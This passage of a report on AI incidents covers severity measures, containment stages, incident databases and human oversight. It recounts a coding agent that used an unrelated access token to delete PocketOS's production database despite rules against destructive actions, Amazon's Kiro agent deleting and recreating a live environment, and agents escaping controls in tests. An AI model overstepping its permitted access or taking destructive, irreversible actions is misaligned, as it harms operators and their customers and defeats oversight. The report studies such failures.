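# How AI Failures Are Contained, and How Severe They Could Become in Critical Infrastructure

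## AI incidents, severity and containment defined

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. Most recorded incidents have harmed a limited number of people for a limited time. That may change as AI enters critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, transport, communications, health care and finance whose disruption endangers safety or the economy. A fault in a power grid can affect far more people, and more seriously, than a fault in a shopping website. Judging whether incidents will stay small requires knowing what has kept them small so far.

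### From hazard to disaster

The definitions most widely used by official bodies come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sorts events by whether harm has happened and how bad it is. An event is an AI incident if one or more AI systems directly or indirectly lead to any of four harms: injury or damage to health, disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of the laws that protect them, or harm to property, communities or the environment. If the harm has not happened but plausibly could, the event is an AI hazard. Hazards include near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.

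| Term | What it covers | Where infrastructure comes in |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | An incident could plausibly follow, or nearly did | A disruption that could happen |
| AI incident | Actual harm | Any disruption of management and operation |
| Serious AI incident | Death, or serious harm | A "serious and irreversible" disruption |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope | A disruption on that scale |

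The classes of actual harm are nested, so every disaster is also a serious incident and every serious incident is also an incident. Perset and Aranda deliberately leave the boundaries imprecise. Each jurisdiction decides for itself what is serious, and some count elections as critical infrastructure. The full definition covers an "event, circumstance or series of events", so several small harms can add up to a serious incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a later OECD paper, is even less strict about what counts as infrastructure. Its proposed reporting form lists critical functions ranging from energy to education and housing.

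The European Union's AI Act uses almost the same definition of a serious incident, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes criteria for deciding when a disruption is "irreversible". A disruption may count as serious if it threatens lives, destroys key infrastructure or disrupts social and economic activity, but it must also be irreversible. The criteria for irreversibility include the need to rebuild physical infrastructure, contamination of water or soil, the loss of patient data or civil registries that nobody can reliably reconstruct, and the disabling of a power substation or rail junction that takes years to replace. The provider of the AI system must report such a disruption within two days of learning of it. If it is still unclear by then whether the damage is permanent, the provider should send an initial report anyway.

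A blackout that covered half a country for a day would not count as a serious incident on this ground if all the equipment survived, while the loss of a single substation could. A death during the blackout would make it a serious incident on a separate ground. The legal label is therefore a weak guide to how many people an incident affected.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the Act's categories of serious incident require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for infringements of fundamental rights. Providers therefore do not have to report near misses, in which a safeguard or luck prevented harm.

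### A rough measure of severity

Severity is how much harm an incident does, judged by how many people it affects, how badly, for how long and how reversibly. For an interrupted service, one rough formula covers the first three:

severity ≈ people reached × loss per person per hour × hours until service returns

If 50,000 people lose a service for three hours, and it is worth €4 an hour to each of them, the loss is €600,000. Because the factors multiply, a failure that affects ten times as many people for ten times as long does a hundred times the harm. The formula also makes a short failure that affects many people comparable with a long one that affects few.

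Financial regulators use similar factors but don't multiply them. Gomez and colleagues list the separate thresholds in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at financial firms: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in two or more member states, and a cost above €100,000. Separate thresholds are easier to check than a multiplied score because nobody has to assign a monetary value to each hour an incident lasts.

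The formula is crude even for simple outages, because the hourly loss rarely stays constant. A hospital with a generator loses little in the first hours of a power cut and a great deal once the fuel runs out. The formula fits other kinds of harm even less well.

Irreversible harm is the clearest case. If a patient dies, service never returns, so the third factor has no value. Gomez and colleagues therefore treat irreversibility as a separate question, asking in four steps whether people can contain the failure, regain control of the system, restore its technical state, and restore the state of society. Society could take years to recover even if an operator restores the system's technical state in an afternoon.

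Harm to rights is also hard to compare with other harms, since no agreed rate converts a wrongful refusal of benefits into hours without electricity. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, rates incidents in ten separate categories, including physical harm, damage to infrastructure, financial loss and human or civil rights, and does not claim that a given level in one category is equivalent to the same level in another. Separate ratings make it harder to escalate incidents whose harm is spread across categories, as Gomez and colleagues found when they tested their own escalation rules on ten cases. A wave of sexual deepfakes and a case of psychological harm to chatbot users each scored level 3 in several categories but did not reach level 4, "severe", in any of them, and the scale had no way to add scores across categories. The framework escalated these cases only by grouping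 many small harms with a shared cause.

Harms of that kind often have no clear beginning either, so there is no moment from which to start timing them. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for low-level harm that is spread over a large population and continues without a discrete start or end. They suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate of such harm, much as banks monitor fraud losses against a baseline.

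Finally, a near miss scores zero, no matter how close it came to causing harm. The formula measures only the severity of an event's consequences, while risk also includes the event's probability.

### Containment as a sequence

Containment is whatever keeps a failure that has already begun from reaching more people or systems, or from lasting longer. It has four stages. First, a person or monitoring tool detects the failure. Staff then limit its spread, for instance by isolating the faulty part or warning other users. Next, they stop it by switching the system off or going back to an earlier version. Finally, they repair the damage and restore the service.

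Bounding a failure is easy to confuse with stopping it. A faulty system can keep producing errors inside a closed boundary without harming anyone new. Switching off a system, on the other hand, may leave wrong settings in other equipment, which continue to do harm until someone finds them.

Every stage adds to the hours in the formula. Slow detection can also increase the number of people reached, which can grow until staff have bounded the failure. Suppose an error cuts off 1,000 more people every hour until staff bound it, and service returns to everyone three hours after that. If staff bound it after *d* hours, the total time lost is 1,000 × (*d*²/2 + 3*d*) person-hours. The total is 3,500 person-hours if staff take one hour and 27,500 if they take five, so a delay five times as long causes nearly eight times the loss.

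*SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), argues that the useful measure of detection is the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to effective containment. In that time, staff must check that the alert is real, work out what it means, pass it to someone with authority, get a decision, act on it and confirm that the action worked. A fast detector can still do badly on this measure if its alerts are mostly false or give the operator nothing to act on.

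Official schemes divide the work in much the same way. The OECD reporting form has boxes for prevention, mitigation, ceasing and remediation. Three US agencies have issued voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents escape their operators' controls during training or evaluation. AI agents are systems that use software tools to carry out a series of actions with little or no approval of each step. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices have five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Developers should also confirm containment before the agents resume work, according to the article.

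Human oversight and restricted deployment are the two safeguards that matter most in what follows. Human oversight means that people review, supervise or override an AI system's outputs or actions, chiefly to detect and stop faults. Restricted deployment means limits on where a system runs, who may use it and what it may do. These limits cap how many people and systems a fault can reach before anyone notices it. The two safeguards overlap in practice. For example, the approach Thapa and colleagues call bounded deployment combines narrow permissions and isolation from other systems with human approval and a way to undo changes.

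### Three ways of depending on AI

The time available for containment depends on whether the AI has a control role or an advisory role in the infrastructure. In a control role, the AI acts directly, for example by opening a valve, rerouting a train or blocking a payment. In an advisory role, it recommends actions for a person to take. The OECD reporting form lists four levels of increasing autonomy: human support, human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop. Human support is advisory, and the last two levels are control roles because a person can at most watch and step in. Human-in-the-loop could fit either role, since the machine may carry out the action once a person has approved it.

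An AI system that only advises people can still be a cause of harm. The European Commission counts an incident as indirectly caused by AI when an AI system's faulty analysis of a medical image leads a physician to a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. The test is whether the harm would have occurred without the fault.

Infrastructure can also depend on AI indirectly, through its software, suppliers or maintenance. A railway with no AI in its signalling may still run code that a contractor wrote with an AI tool, or follow a repair schedule based on a supplier's forecasting model. This kind of dependence is the hardest to see. Thapa and colleagues describe an AI supply chain that includes training data, models, cloud services and update channels, much of it controlled by vendors. They also describe "shadow AI", the use of AI tools that an organisation has not approved or recorded, for tasks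 such as troubleshooting or writing code. Managers who do not know that their staff use these tools cannot plan for losing them.

Any of these forms can deepen through embedding, the process by which an organisation comes to depend on an AI system for its ordinary work. Staff who once consulted a tool now and then may become unable to work a shift without it, even if its official role stays the same.

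### A wrong recommendation in a control room

In an imaginary grid company, control-room staff use an AI assistant that reads the state of the network and recommends which circuit breakers to open or close. Two lines feed a town of 60,000 people, and one is out for maintenance. After a faulty update from the vendor, the assistant misreads the code for "under maintenance", treats both lines as live, and recommends opening the breaker on the only line still carrying power. We assume that each hour without electricity costs each resident €5. Thapa and colleagues sketch a similar scenario, but in theirs an attacker has corrupted the assistant's sources, whereas the failure here is accidental.

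| What happens | People | Hours | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator rejects the advice | 0 | 0 | €0 |
| The operator accepts it, then reverses the switching | 60,000 | 1 | €300,000 |
| The assistant operates the breaker itself | 60,000 | 3 | €900,000 |
| Ten companies accept the same advice and reverse it | 600,000 | 1 | €3 million |
| Ten companies accept it and cannot work without the assistant | 600,000 | 12 | €36 million |

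When the assistant only advises, an operator who compares the advice with her own network display sees the error and refuses, and the event is a near miss. If she is tired or in a hurry and accepts, the town loses power, but she knows what she did and can undo it within the hour. If the assistant controls the breaker itself, no operator has touched it, so staff must first find out that the assistant opened it and then make sure that it will not do so again.

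The number of users matters because every company that installed the vendor's update has the flaw that came with it. For all ten to fail together, each must also have a line out at the same time. That would be unlikely on most days, but more likely in a season when grid companies schedule much of their maintenance.

A fallback is a way of keeping a service running, often by hand, when the usual system is unavailable. Staff who still practise switching from diagrams can turn the assistant off and carry on. If they have lost the skill, or the company has retired the old displays, the town has to wait for the vendor's repair. The same wrong recommendation costs 120 times as much in the last case in the table as in the second. The flat rate of €5 an hour probably understates the cost of the last case, since losses tend to rise as batteries and fuel run down.

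But none of these cases would meet the Commission's test for a serious and irreversible disruption if the equipment survived. If the wrong switching had burned out a transformer that takes years to replace, even the €300,000 case might qualify. A company without an assistant could still be at risk, because a contractor's AI tool could put the same error into the network diagram the company's operators use.

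The ten companies have suffered a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail at once because they share a component, a flaw or an update. If the blackout then stops the towns' water pumps and telephone masts, it becomes a cascade, in which the failure of one system causes failures in others that depend on it.

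## How severe recorded AI incidents have been

Public records suggest that most AI incidents have done limited harm, although the records contain some grave exceptions and leave out a great deal. The records come from three main sources. Editors of the AI Incident Database collect reports of individual cases, mostly from the news. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of those cases. The OECD runs a separate monitor that automatically finds and labels events in news articles.

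### Counts and ratings

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, ending with Incident 1618. An earlier roundup by Atherton lists 108 added in the three months to January. Of the 148 newer entries, 76 concern scams, political influence campaigns, sexual imagery, or other misuse of people's images, voices and private data. Another 19 concern errors in formal documents, such as invented citations in court filings. Robots, robotaxis and other physical systems account for 18, and AI agents and cybersecurity for 11.

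Many of these cases are small. A name-reading system skipped graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona, and two delivery robots crashed into bus shelters in Chicago. "Limited" describes the typical incident, but the same batch includes two that were too severe for that label, if the reports about them are right. Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones reportedly underestimated the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. An AI targeting system reportedly played a part in a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school.

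The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the MIT tracker covers 1,600 incidents. The tracker's model rates each one for ten types of harm, on a scale that the Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* defines as 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The Initiative reports that only one incident has scored above negligible for direct environmental damage, but that the number with moderate or high scores in several categories has risen every year since 2012 and almost doubled between 2023 and 2024. More harm, more use of AI or more reporting could each explain that rise.

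The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that about half of the incidents were intentional and that the most common purpose of the systems involved was making deepfake videos. A scammer's deepfake counts as an AI incident even though the system that made it may have worked as designed. An average across the database is therefore a poor measure of how well organisations contain their own failures.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) has a far larger count, with about 19,051 events listed in mid-November 2026. That total includes hazards as well as incidents, and the automatic labels can be overly inclusive. For example, the monitor counted a 12-hour Microsoft outage as an AI incident because the outage affected the Copilot assistant along with email and messaging, even though Microsoft denied that AI had caused it. It also counted an attempted phone scam in Greece as an incident, although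 the intended victims spotted the fraud and lost no money. Entries name the types of harm but have no severity rating, so the monitor doesn't measure how severe incidents have been.

### Infrastructure harm in the MIT ratings

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) is the most detailed statistical study of the MIT ratings. It uses a June 2026 copy of the data, with 44,940 ratings of 1,498 incidents. Each incident has three ratings for each of the ten types of harm: one for direct harm, one for indirect harm, and one for harm that the model infers from the description.

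Giudici and colleagues first calculated a severity score for each type of harm, separately for the direct, indirect and inferred ratings. The score is based on the share of incidents at or below each severity level, and it rises as ratings shift towards the severe end. It uses only the order of the levels, so it doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. For direct harm, infrastructure had the second-lowest score, 0.2514. Environmental harm had the lowest, 0.2499, with almost every incident rated negligible. Infrastructure's score is so close to this that nearly all of its ratings must also be at the bottom of the scale.

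They then combined the direct, indirect and inferred ratings to measure concentration, meaning how far the incidents pile up at the same level. For each type of harm, they made a table with five rows, one for each level from 1 to 5, and three columns for the direct, indirect and inferred ratings. Each cell holds a number of incidents. One of their two main indices, the relative distance-Gini, compares every row with every other row:

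R = (1 / 2*dn*²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ √[ Σₛ (*aᵢₛ* − *aⱼₛ*)² / *āₛ*² ]

Here *n* is the number of rows (5), *d* is the number of columns (3), *aᵢₛ* is the number of incidents in row *i* and column *s*, and *āₛ* is the average of column *s*. If incidents were spread evenly over the five levels, every difference and R itself would be zero. If every incident had the same rating, one row would hold five times the column average and the others would be empty. The distance between the full row and any empty one would be √(3 × 5²), or about 8.66. The sum includes eight such pairs, so R would be 8 × 8.66 / 150, or about 0.462.

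| Type of harm | Severity score (direct) | Concentration (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.2499 | 0.4612 |
| Infrastructure | 0.2514 | 0.4592 |
| Physical | 0.2730 | 0.4377 |
| Financial | 0.3063 | 0.3909 |
| Malicious content | 0.3588 | 0.3592 |

Infrastructure has the second-highest concentration, but its severity ratings are uniformly low. Its concentration score, R, is 0.4592, very close to the 0.462 that identical ratings would produce. The formula ignores the order of the rows, so R would be 0.462 whether all the incidents were negligible or all were catastrophic. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high concentration does not mean greater severity or more people affected, though they suggest that these categories may deserve closer examination.

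The low scores for infrastructure harm also cover all 1,498 incidents, most of which had nothing to do with infrastructure. A deepfake of a politician, for example, is correctly rated negligible. The study therefore supports the claim that AI incidents have rarely harmed infrastructure, but not that such harm is mild when it happens.

Typical ratings are low, but a few incidents were severe. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated 1, but ten are rated 5. A 2018 incident that harmed airline passengers and crew is rated 4 for direct physical harm.

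### Weaknesses in the data

The severity ratings are not very reliable. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents using the same instructions as the models. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several models agreed with the experts' final joint ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but that is a low standard. The initiative also warns that models can cluster their ratings in a narrow part of the scale. Such clustering would raise the concentration that Giudici and colleagues measured even if the real harms varied widely.

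Classifications also change between versions of the tracker. The MIT AI Risk Initiative once classed 35% of incidents as "high risk" under the EU's AI Act, and now classes 26% that way. New incidents may explain some of the drop, but the classifier may also have labelled old ones differently.

Other problems come from the choice of what to record. In the latest roundup, Atherton describes how reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led him to search for earlier cases there. The cluster of entries he added reflects his research as well as events in Kosovo. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that raw counts mix up how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often each use causes harm. For example, a count can double because twice as many people use a system that is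 no more dangerous than before.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that news coverage also favours sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow, widespread harm. Welfare and benefits scandals, in which automated decisions wrong many people over several years, fit poorly into a list of separate events. Entries also vary widely in how much harm they represent. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Their estimate of the number of individual cases rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because some of the 2025 entries covered many people.

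Companies have good reasons to keep AI failures private. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains that a careful written account of a failure is what a plaintiff's lawyer would want to find. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies and governments would share their own records, but few have. Many companies do collect user complaints and bug reports, which could serve some of the same purposes.

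Reporting laws do little to fill this gap. Mengesha and colleagues found that EU law does not require authorities to combine or publish the serious-incident reports they receive. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, apply only to a handful of leading AI developers and to the most serious events. An industrial company that caught an AI error just in time would usually have no reason to tell anyone. The databases therefore contain few near misses, even though near misses are the best evidence of which safeguards work.

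### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held the live data those firms depended on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a first-hand account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

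The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a mismatched login credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. To do so, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's team had created that token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the backups on the same volume.

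PocketOS noticed almost at once, and Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But more than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

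Railway then recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane confirming this on 27 April, three days after the deletion. Abdelwahab gives the hosting company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for all its customers and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. He does not say outright that Railway used the off-site copies to restore PocketOS's data. He accepts that the token gave access to everything in the account and that Railway had not made narrower options obvious.

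Neither the written rules against destructive actions nor the limits on the agent's access stopped the deletion. Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the agent used an older interface that deleted data immediately. The harm stayed small because it affected one software company and its customers, who could find most of their lost bookings elsewhere until Railway recovered the database. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the older interface.

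The recovery may have depended on circumstances that another company could not count on. Another customer lost a volume on 13 April through the same deletion command and asked for help on Railway's support forum (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway may have looked harder for a way to recover Crane's data because his post had drawn wide attention, but the two cases may also have differed technically.

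### The disruption at Amazon Web Services

The second case is a disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in December 2025. The Financial Times reported it, citing four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers use to track their cloud spending. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them. Such a change normally required a second person's approval, but the engineers did not ask for it.

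Amazon disputes the blame, attributing the disruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and arguing that the same could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It describes the event as extremely limited, affecting only one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 geographic regions. It says computing, storage and databases kept working and that it received no customer enquiries. Amazon also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS.

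Both accounts of the cause could be correct. The access settings made the deletion possible, and the agent chose to carry it out. A human engineer with the same access could have made the same mistake, but neither account establishes whether one would have. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the newspaper reported no figures that would let outsiders check.

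In October 2025, AWS suffered a 15-hour outage that took many customers' apps and websites offline, according to the Financial Times. The Kiro disruption lasted almost as long, at 13 hours, but reached far fewer people and interrupted a less important service. Its severity was low despite the slow recovery because it stayed within one region and customers could wait half a day to check their spending.

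Amazon afterwards required peer review for access to production systems, which suggests that it saw missing oversight as part of the problem. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the company had also written an internal report on the cause but never published it. If employees had not spoken to the newspaper, the disruption might never have become public.

### Rival explanations of the record

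There are at least seven possible reasons why most recorded incidents have been small. Several could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Human oversight | Worse incidents where people stop reviewing AI actions or review them in a hurry |
| Restricted deployment | Worse incidents when the same system gets wider access |
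| Low-stakes uses | Worse incidents as AI moves into hospitals, power grids and similar settings |
| Weak capability | Worse incidents as models improve, even in the same setting |
| Slack in surrounding systems | Worse incidents where there are no backups, spare time or manual alternatives |
| Under-reporting | Severe past incidents come to light when companies have to disclose them |
| Luck | Many near misses that could easily have been severe |

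Nobody approved the deletions in the PocketOS and Kiro incidents, so human approval cannot explain why the incidents stayed small. Oversight can still be useful, but errors that reviewers catch usually go unrecorded, so public records contain mostly the failures that reviewers did not catch. A fair test of oversight would compare similar tasks with and without human review.

The same two cases give restricted deployment mixed support. Both agents had more access than their tasks required, and both used it to delete something important. Broader limits still confined the damage to a single company's data in one case and a single service in one region in the other. If either agent had had access to more systems, the same mistake could have done much more harm.

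Low stakes may still explain why the Kiro disruption mattered so little, but they no longer explain the record as a whole, as they once seemed to. In *AI Accidents*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Arnold and Toner (2021) observed that organisations had so far used AI mostly in "seemingly lower-stakes settings", such as ranking news feeds, targeting adverts and recognising speech. They warned that accidents would become more damaging as AI entered critical systems. Their description of how AI is used is now out of date. Robotaxis carry passengers on public roads, and Mengesha and colleagues describe growing use in health care and critical infrastructure. About a quarter of the incidents in the MIT tracker already involve uses that it classifies as high risk under EU law.

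A later CSET report, based on cases in the AI Incident Database, found that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". Many harms came from single-purpose systems, which are much less capable than the newest general models. This counts against the idea that incidents have stayed small because models are weak. The report could only study systems that people had already used, so it does not rule out much worse harm from stronger models in future.

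Greater capability can also prevent some incidents and contribute to others. The share of incidents that the tracker attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Better models may make fewer simple mistakes. But the PocketOS agent did its damage partly because it was capable enough to find a token in an unrelated file and use it, whereas a weaker tool would probably have stopped at the failed login.

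Slack explains the PocketOS case better than any safeguard on the agent. The rental firms could reconstruct bookings by hand, and a delay at a rental desk is rarely dangerous. A hospital that lost three months of medication records would have far less time to reconstruct them and fewer other sources to work from. Slack depends on the organisation around the AI system, so a company can lose it without changing the AI, for example by closing an old booking system that staff could have gone back to.

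Under-reporting is harder to judge. Anonymous employees disclosed the Kiro disruption, which turned out to be small, but one leak doesn't reveal what other companies have kept private. A severe failure of a power grid or a bank would be hard to hide, but AI's role in it could easily stay secret. The record is therefore probably more reliable on how often large disruptions happen than on how often AI contributes to them.

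Luck is the most worrying explanation for the limited harm so far because it could make poor safeguards look effective. AI agents have reached outside systems during tests, and some of those incidents might have done more harm if the target had been different. Luck may therefore have mattered, but these cases don't show how much, and the record is too short to show how often rare disasters occur. To distinguish luck from good containment, researchers would need systematic reports of near misses and data on how often people use each system and what access it has.

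## How human oversight stops failures, and when it does not

People can approve an AI system's action beforehand, supervise the system as it runs, or review what it did afterwards. Any of these can stop or limit a failure if the person sees and understands the relevant facts and has enough time and authority to act. Nobody reviewed the deletions at PocketOS and Amazon Web Services beforehand, so we can learn little from them about how well human oversight works.

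*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, which policy documents often conflate. Control is operational and prevents failures, either through limits set in advance or through intervention while the system runs. Oversight belongs to policy and governance, or takes place after the event. It works by detecting failures, repairing them, or giving managers a reason to prevent the next one. Detecting a failure does not stop it, so oversight meant to prevent harm always needs some means of control as well. PocketOS, for example, could detect the deletion but not undo it.

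### Approval before action

One form of oversight requires a person to approve each action the AI proposes before it takes effect. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) recommends this for infrastructure decisions where an error could do major harm, such as restoring or reconfiguring a service after a failure. The recommendation is based on safety standards and research on crises, not on trials.

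To stop a mistaken recommendation to open a circuit breaker, the grid operator in the earlier example must see the proposed switching and some evidence that doesn't come from the assistant, such as her own network display. She must know what the switching would do and which lines are out for maintenance. She also needs time to compare the proposal with the evidence before the next recommendation arrives, and the authority to refuse without first proving that the assistant is wrong.

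If any of these is missing, approval becomes a formality. Manheim and Homewood describe automated systems in which people are present only "to check a box", because the design does not let them use their judgement. Knowledge can be the hardest requirement to meet. When a language model changes the code of a complex system, even its own developers often do not understand every effect, so Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can meaningfully supervise such changes in real time. Automated tests before release are a better safeguard in these cases.

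Approval also has to be hard to skip, since people may act without it, as the AWS engineers did with Kiro. Software that blocks a change until a second person approves it is a much stronger control than a rule that engineers can forget.

### Live supervision with override

In live supervision, the AI acts on its own while a person watches and can interrupt it. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, watching is oversight and overriding is control. Sharma and Pursiainen consider live supervision suitable for predictive maintenance and steady operation. They would leave millisecond load balancing to automation with built-in safety limits, since people cannot act that fast.

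The supervisor must see both what the AI is doing and the state of the equipment, including the early signs of trouble. She must know what normal operation looks like, or she won't recognise a departure from it. She also needs an override that works and permission to use it immediately. The time limit is strict:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm

A supervisor who needs 20 seconds to respond cannot prevent a harm that takes ten seconds to occur, however alert she is, but she may still be able to shorten how long it lasts.

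Live supervision can also lapse when the use of a system changes. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that responds to a fault by pulling over and waiting for instructions. This is reasonable when an adult on board will notice the fault, but it may fail if the company starts using the car for deliveries with nobody inside.

### Bainbridge's ironies and the Uber crash

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified the basic weakness of live supervision in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before modern AI. She argued that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", which the designers may have done little to support. The operator has to monitor the automation and, if it fails, call for help or take over. Taking over requires the manual skill to stabilise the process and enough understanding to diagnose the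 fault.

Automation removes the easy parts of an operator's job, which can make the hard parts harder. An operator who rarely intervenes gets little practice, so her skills can fade. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) explains that she also needs time to switch from watching to acting. She is therefore likely to take over at a difficult moment with little preparation.

Human oversight did not prevent the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test car running Uber's experimental driving system hit her as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. Uber's design relied on the car's only operator, who sat in the driver's seat, to intervene if the system failed. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving.

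The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019), and the system initially classified her as a vehicle. Its designers had made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The system kept changing its classification and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, Smart Cities Dive reports. The operator was looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. She had been driving for about 19 minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

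The operator might have braked in time if she had been watching the road. If she had waited for the system to recognise the danger, she would have had 1.2 seconds to look up, understand and act, which is hardly enough. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If that is right, better software would have prevented a collision that human supervision did not.

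### Review afterwards

Some reviewers examine logs, samples of decisions, complaints and appeals after the system has acted. They need a record complete enough to reconstruct what the system did and what information it used, and they need to know what the right decision would have been. They must find the error before the harm accumulates or becomes permanent, and they need the authority to reverse the decision, compensate the people affected and change the system.

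Review after the fact works well when errors are easy to undo. Manheim and Homewood point to banks, which miss some fraud as it happens but find it soon enough to reverse the payment. A grid company can likewise close a breaker that should never have opened. When the harm is irreversible, review helps only by preventing the same error from happening again.

Some errors also distort the data that reviewers would use to detect them. If a forecasting system sends more police to one district, officers will record more crime there, and the new records will seem to confirm the forecast. A reviewer who relies on those records could conclude that the system works.

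### How many decisions reviewers can check

Even skilled reviewers can review only a limited number of decisions. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions a day and 1% of them, or ten, are harmful. If reviewers check every decision and catch 90% of the harmful ones, they stop nine and miss one.

The organisation then expands the system to 100,000 decisions a day with the same staff, who can check at most 2,000. The system now makes 1,000 harmful decisions a day. A random sample of 2,000 contains about 20 of them, and the reviewers catch 18. The other 982 go undetected.

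Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple metric for cases like this, the product of coverage, detection and remediation rates. If coverage means the share of harmful decisions that reviewers see, then:

harmful decisions that slip through = all harmful decisions × (1 − coverage × detection × remediation)

If staff review 2% of 1,000 faulty AI decisions, detect 90% of the faults in those they review, and correct every fault they detect, 982 faulty decisions remain uncorrected: 1,000 × (1 − 0.02 × 0.90 × 1.00) = 982. Staff can review a larger share of the faulty decisions without checking more decisions overall if they choose the risky ones.

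| Decisions a day | Decisions that staff check | Harmful decisions they see | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 at random | 20 | 18 | 982 |
| 100,000 | The 2,000 rated riskiest, with half of the harmful ones among them | 500 | 450 | 550 |
| 100,000 | The 2,000 rated riskiest, with all of the harmful ones among them | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

Targeting can therefore make the same staff 25 to 50 times as effective. Perfect targeting returns the rate of missed harm to its level before the expansion, one in 1,000 decisions, but the staff now miss 100 harmful decisions a day instead of one.

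Targeting can also create a new failure, because if the risk rating treats some kind of harmful decision as safe, reviewers will never see it. A small random sample guards against this. If staff set aside 200 of their 2,000 checks for randomly chosen decisions, they should see about 60 harmful ones over 30 days, enough to reveal a large category that the rating misses. They can also rank decisions by how bad an error would be instead of how likely it is. A grid company might have someone check every action that could damage a transformer and leave routine ones alone, which would reduce the severity of failures more than their number.

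The example assumes that the share of harmful decisions stays at 1%, that reviewers can undo or block everything they catch, and that they never reject a good decision. If reviewers instead wrongly rejected 2% of the 990 good decisions in the original case, they would block about 20 good decisions while stopping nine harmful ones.

The example also assumes that detection stays at 90% when the number of checks doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. Ten reviewers working eight-hour days would have 4.8 minutes per check before the expansion and 2.4 minutes after it.

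### How well reviewers judge AI advice

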